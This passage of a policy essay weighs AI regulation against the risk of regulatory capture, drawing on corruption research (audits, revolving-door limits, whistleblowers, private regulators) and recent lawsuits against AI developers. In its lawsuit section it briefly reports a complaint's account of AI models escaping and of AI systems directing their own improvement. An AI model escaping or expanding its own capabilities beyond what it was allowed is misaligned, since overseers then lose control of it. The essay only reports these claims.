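| Chance of capture | Largest acceptable h if r is 10% | Largest acceptable h if r is 50% |
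|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 35% |
| 60% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Ngo and Kokotajlo could therefore agree about how corrupt governments are and still disagree about the law. If both thought a captured law would add 5 percentage points of risk, someone who puts r at 10% should oppose it and someone who puts r at 50% should support it. Hanson similarly grants that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies. Evidence of corruption changes c, but if the chance of capture is 60%, it takes a great deal of corruption to outweigh a fivefold difference in r.

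The formula also shows that Garrabrant's advice is sound for people who think a law would hardly help if the danger is great, but that campaigners who think a ban would work in that case have no reason to follow it. Suppose someone thinks r is equally likely to be 80% or 5%. If the law would remove 30% of the risk either way, the largest acceptable h is 8.5%, and most of the law's value comes from the 80% case. If the law would remove only 5% of the risk in the 80% case, because humanity would probably lose anyway, the limit falls to 1.8%.

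### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a captured law does no good. But Carpenter and Moss suspect that capture is often weak, so that the regulation still does more good than harm. If a captured law did a third as much good as a working one, the limits at a 60% chance of capture would rise from 2% to 3% and from 10% to 15%.

The formula also assumes that a working law does no harm. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Barnett suggested that a one-year pause would have to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7% of people die each year and advanced AI might have saved them. This is a high estimate of the harm, since it assumes that AI would end death almost as soon as it arrived. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points and have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. On those figures, a one-year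 pause gains 10 − 0.7 = 9.3 points, and a ten-year pause gains 20 − 7 = 13. If Kokotajlo is five times too optimistic, a one-year pause still gains 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 points, but a ten-year pause loses 7 − 4 = 3. A one-year pause is better than none on either estimate, so people who disagree about a ten-year pause could still agree on a short one. Barnett was open to a short pause but not convinced that it would help enough.

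Laws also differ widely in h, and a more powerful law usually has a larger h as well as a larger e. The main danger of a captured reporting duty is that worthless reports reassure the public, while a captured world inspectorate with its own police could lead to permanent tyranny. The objections from Barnett and Hanson therefore give good reason to fear decades of global enforcement, but little reason to oppose the reporting laws that American states have passed.

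People also disagree about which catastrophe would be worse. Rudi C would choose extinction over permanent totalitarianism, while most people would presumably choose the reverse. Anyone who thinks one is much worse has to give it more weight, so people who agree on the probabilities could still disagree about whether a corrupted restriction is worse than none.

Finally, the formula leaves out time. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the institutions that could oversee very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists. A weak law passed early could give inspectors the experience they would need to enforce a stronger one. But it could also give companies several years to win allies in the new agency.

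### Whether the alternatives need less honest government

Critics of restrictions usually propose alternatives, most of which also depend on government. The most common is liability, which lets victims sue. The economist John Cochrane prefers the rule of law and competition to preemptive rules, according to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*. One reader of that piece agreed that governments would regulate AI badly, but favoured an international pause because it would demand less technical competence from officials.

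Liability has some protection against corruption. A company can't cultivate jurors for years as it can a regulator, because a court picks them at random for a single case. Much of liability law already exists, so companies would have to get a legislature to vote to remove it. They might succeed, since legislatures can limit or abolish the right to sue. Ball notes that phone and electricity companies already have broad protection from liability when customers misuse their services.

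Liability also has weaknesses unrelated to corruption. Ball reports that only about half the money awarded reaches victims, and that lawyers tend to sue the richest company instead of the guiltiest. He worries that judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards.

The biggest gap is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. A developer worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would create an expected damage of $100 billion (0.01 × $10 trillion), but could expect to pay at most $5 billion (0.01 × $500 billion). It would have reason to spend up to $5 billion on preventing the accident, when society would want it to spend up to $100 billion.

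Ball would replace part of this system with competing private regulators, and his plan works like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private organisations to write safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which audits it about once a year.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, unless it behaved recklessly or deceitfully.
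4. If a private regulator neglects its job, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the protection.

Ball designed the last step to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, since one careless company could cause all the others to lose their protection. He also suggests limits on staff who come from the industry and rules about selling shares in AI companies. Private regulators could pay experts more than the government does, and donors could fund them when Congress will not. Ball points out that the agency enforcing the chip export controls has never received the money it needs, although both parties support its work.

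But developers would still choose who inspects them, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The plan would then depend on the commission, whose members would include agency heads and people chosen by Congress and the president. Even an honest commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if that immediately removed most of the industry's protection from lawsuits. A corrupt legislature could also pass that protection and neglect the oversight, which would be worse than no law because victims would lose their right to sue and gain nothing in return. Ball's plan needs fewer honest officials than a licensing agency does, but it still needs them for the most important decisions, such as whether to revoke a licence.

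Company self-restraint seems to need the least from government, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that companies left to the market spend too little on safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use their own safety tests and alignment methods to steer regulators' attention. Voluntary measures can therefore serve to influence regulators even if the engineers who carry them out are sincere.

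Developers could slow down more easily if they all did it together, but competition law makes coordination risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter them from cooperating even on safety research, and cites a request from Anthropic for clearer rules. An agreement to delay new models would look even more like a cartel. Companies would probably want the government's approval first, and a corrupt administration could approve a pact among its friends but prosecute its critics for a similar one.

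## Safeguards against capture and how well they work

Restrictions on AI need at least some honest officials, and so do most of the alternatives. Governments have tried many ways of keeping officials honest, and economists have tested a few of them in experiments. The best evidence is about theft and bribery, but the greater danger to American AI law is probably influence that is legal.

### Government audits

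In a government audit, officials from a separate agency check how others have spent money or used their powers. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. In 283 randomly chosen villages, people learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

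To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. About 27.7% of the money was missing in ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

So even when an audit was certain to happen, it prevented less than a third of the losses. Auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. Village officials also gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing.

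In the earlier bribery model, audits deter officials only through the risk of punishment. Suppose one audit in 50 produces proof of a crime. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% then raises the chance of punishment from 0.08% to 2%. For an official who would lose $20 million, the expected loss rises from $16,000 to $400,000, which is still far less than the value of a $900 million favour. To find proof more often, auditors of an AI agency would need access to officials' messages and bank records as well as the agency's files.

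Olken also tried getting villagers to watch their officials. Hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance at public meetings about the project by about 40%, but total losses hardly changed. Workers had a reason to check their own wages, and less wage money went missing. Stolen gravel hurt everyone a little, so few people pursued it, much as Olson would have predicted. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did so, the comments were kinder although more money was missing, so the heads seem to have given the forms to friendly villagers.

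Brazil's audits made corrupt mayors less likely to be re-elected when voters learned the results before an election. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared mayors audited before the 2004 elections with mayors audited afterwards. Where auditors reported two corruption violations, an audit before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. With three violations, the reduction was almost fourteen points. In places with a local radio station, an audit before the vote reduced the chance of re-election by eleven points for mayors with two violations and raised it by seventeen for mayors with a clean report.

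*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) used later lotteries to test whether the effect lasted. Municipalities that had been audited before had 8% less corruption than those being audited for the first time. The paper attributes 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences and most of the rest to elections. Including the effect on neighbouring municipalities, it estimates savings of about R$567,000 a year per municipality, or roughly an eighth of the money lost to corruption.

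The audits did less to improve the officials who worked under the mayors. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the only short-run gain was in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. The timing of audits also matters. Avis and colleagues cite research from Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, and corruption fell for a while and then rose again.

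An AI agency could copy the lottery by randomly selecting some of its licences, exemptions and inspection reports for a second team to review and publish. This would mainly deter bribery and favouritism in carrying out the law. It would not affect a legislator who legally depends on donors, because an auditor would find no violation. A government can also weaken the lottery by choosing audit targets itself, as Brazil has done more often since 2015.

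### Independent staff and money

The Brazilian auditors got their jobs through a competitive examination, earned high salaries and worked in teams. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that the auditors were corrupt or went easier on mayors with powerful allies. An AI agency with similar staff would depend less on what companies told it.

Hiring leading AI researchers would be hard because most American federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and these researchers can earn many times that. Britain's AI Security Institute has nevertheless recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such recruits may share the outlook of their former colleagues, a problem Beim found among bank supervisors.

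An agency also needs money that a hostile legislature can't easily cut. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. Fees protect an agency's budget from legislators but make it depend on how well the industry does. They would be a poor fit for a ban on frontier training, because the agency would lose its income if the ban worked. Congress could instead set aside tax money for several years at a time, though a later Congress could take it back.

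### Limits on the revolving door

Former US senators must wait two years before they lobby Congress, and former House members must wait one. During that time they can still advise lobbyists who contact Congress.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the revolving door does. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had, on the whole, been tougher than other lawyers there. Lawyers can show future employers their skill by winning cases. AI evaluators might likewise impress future employers by finding dangerous flaws, unless those employers don't want them to look for flaws.

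Waiting periods remove only part of the temptation. If an evaluator could earn an extra $500,000 a year at a developer for ten years, a two-year wait would cost her $1 million of the $5 million. A lifetime ban would remove the temptation entirely, but few experts would take the government job. The government could pay former staff during a shorter wait, which would at least make the rule fairer to them.

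### Disclosure of meetings and money

American lobbyists have to report who pays them, roughly how much, and which subjects they lobby on, but not which officials they met or what wording they asked for. The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which is closer to what an outsider would need to trace a weakened legal definition to a company. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives to a super PAC can often keep its own donors secret.

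Disclosure can expose influence that is legal, which audits mostly miss. But somebody has to use the information, as radio stations did in Brazil, and few stations would report a meeting about how to count an AI model's calculations.

Researchers can also fail to disclose ties to industry. Casper and colleagues point out that an article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One was a vice president at Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. A legislator reading the article would want to know about these ties, though they don't make its argument wrong.

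### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a falsified safety test or a hidden training run that no inspector would find. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

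California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an accountant who noticed payments to an inspector would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, but it may fail if the people being reported control it. Olken's comment forms failed when the people under scrutiny controlled their distribution.

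The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of a serious danger to the public even if the company had broken no law. A worker fired for making a report could get her job back with double the lost pay, and a company could not make her sign these rights away. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the policy in 2024 after it became public.

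Whistleblower laws protect an employee's salary better than the value of her shares. An engineer with $10 million of her employer's shares could lose much of it if her report stopped a new model. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. A 30% share of the largest fine under SB 53 would be $300,000. Higher fines would increase the reward but also give her a reason to exaggerate. Her report also does no good if the only office that can receive it is captured.

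### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose moving much of the technical work of regulation out of government. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Under their plan, a government decides what result it wants, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. It then licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve this. Each developer must hire one of them and may switch to another. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

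Unlike Ball's plan, which attracts developers by protecting them from lawsuits, this one requires them to take part. Its main purpose is to draw investment and skilled people into testing AI, but it could also make capture harder. An agency would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated.

Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which the government didn't formally oversee before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing, whose supervision was underfunded. They also warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

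That warning applies to frontier developers. If three regulators share six developers equally, each has two clients, and offending one could cost it half its income. If ten regulators share a thousand companies equally, losing one client costs a regulator 1% of its income. The plan therefore suits hospitals and banks that use AI more than it suits the companies building the most powerful models. A government could assign regulators to those companies at random, as in Gujarat, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't create political will.

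### Several authorities at once

A company that captures one authority may still face others. American and British authorities both punished Innospec for paying bribes abroad. Suppose Congress, a state and the European Union each have a 60% chance of being captured on AI. If these chances are independent, all three will be captured about 22% of the time (0.6³). But they may not be independent, because the same companies lobby in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels, and a single federal preemption law could override every state's AI laws at once.

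Courts could also restrain AI developers. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems. If the nonprofits won, a judge would impose a pause on five of the leading developers without a vote in any legislature.

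The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's models in July and cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of similar events. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves are unlawful, among other practices. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

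No statute plainly forbids building superintelligence, so the advocacy groups suing AI companies need an indirect argument. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted in a doctors' association's 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

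The harder obstacles come later. Most of the feared harm lies in the future, and California judges can refuse to use this law to settle complex economic questions that they think belong to the legislature. The companies may argue that the order would restrict free speech. A judge who sided with the plaintiffs would still have to define a "more capable" system, which legislators have found hard enough. Lawyers were already sceptical in September, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

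State attorneys general are asking for less and may have a better chance. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. The states must prove that the company's statements misled people and, where they blame ChatGPT for injuries, that ChatGPT caused them. OpenAI may also claim that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a case against another company, Character.AI.

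Suits like these can force a company to hand over internal documents, though a victory for the states would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Such suits have changed an industry before. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and other states followed. In 1998 a national tobacco bill failed in the Senate, but a few months later the companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and publish internal documents.

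### Demands for more evidence

Those documents helped show how the tobacco industry had delayed regulation by demanding more proof. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former research director at British American Tobacco who later turned against the industry: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They see a risk that such demands could delay AI regulation too. Governor Newsom, for instance, called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047.

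Many people who ask for evidence are sincere, and a ban based on a mistaken theory would do harm. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Uncertainty can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but it is a reason to adopt the other rules sooner, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little incentive to publish it. Lawyers even advise companies not to write down dangers when the record could later help someone sue them.

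Suppose there is a 50% chance that current models are dangerous, and that only dangerous models cause serious incidents. If companies report voluntarily, the public has a 10% chance of hearing about an incident within a year when the models are dangerous. With a legal duty to report, the chance is 80%. After a year without news, the chance that the models are dangerous should be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47% with voluntary reports, and

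(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17% with compulsory ones.

A year without reported problems is therefore reassuring only if someone is required to report them. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 policies for gathering evidence about AI risks, while the United States had fully adopted one. Several American states have since passed reporting laws. Companies can still use these laws to delay limits on AI, by offering more reports whenever someone proposes a limit.

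### Who would pass the safeguards?

Congress would have to pass many of these safeguards, including longer waiting periods for its own members. An objector can say that a Congress corrupt enough to need them is too corrupt to adopt them. The same objection applies to an agency that has to ask a hostile president for independent auditors.

The objection is strongest when one institution controls everything. In Brazil, the federal government audited the mayors, who could not refuse. Avis and colleagues cite research by Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, who attribute the long decline of American corruption to political competition, an active press and independent courts. All three can begin without a clean legislature, although a determined government can weaken them all.

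Politicians also sometimes reform a system they have profited from, usually after a scandal or disaster. In the 1870s American party leaders handed out federal jobs to their supporters and expected part of the salaries in return. In July 1881 a man who had wanted such a job shot President James Garfield, who died that September. Congress did little until the Republicans lost the House of Representatives in November 1882. Many Republicans then wanted to protect their appointees from the Democrats, and two months later the outgoing Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required competitive examinations for some federal jobs and banned forced contributions from federal employees. President Chester Arthur, who had risen through New York's patronage system, signed it.

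The Act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first. Later presidents extended it, often to protect their own appointees before leaving office, and by 1900 it covered about 40%. Selfish politicians had passed a weak safeguard, and it took almost two decades to become a strong one. That would be too slow if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect. The scandal that prompts AI reform could also be a disaster that not everybody survives.
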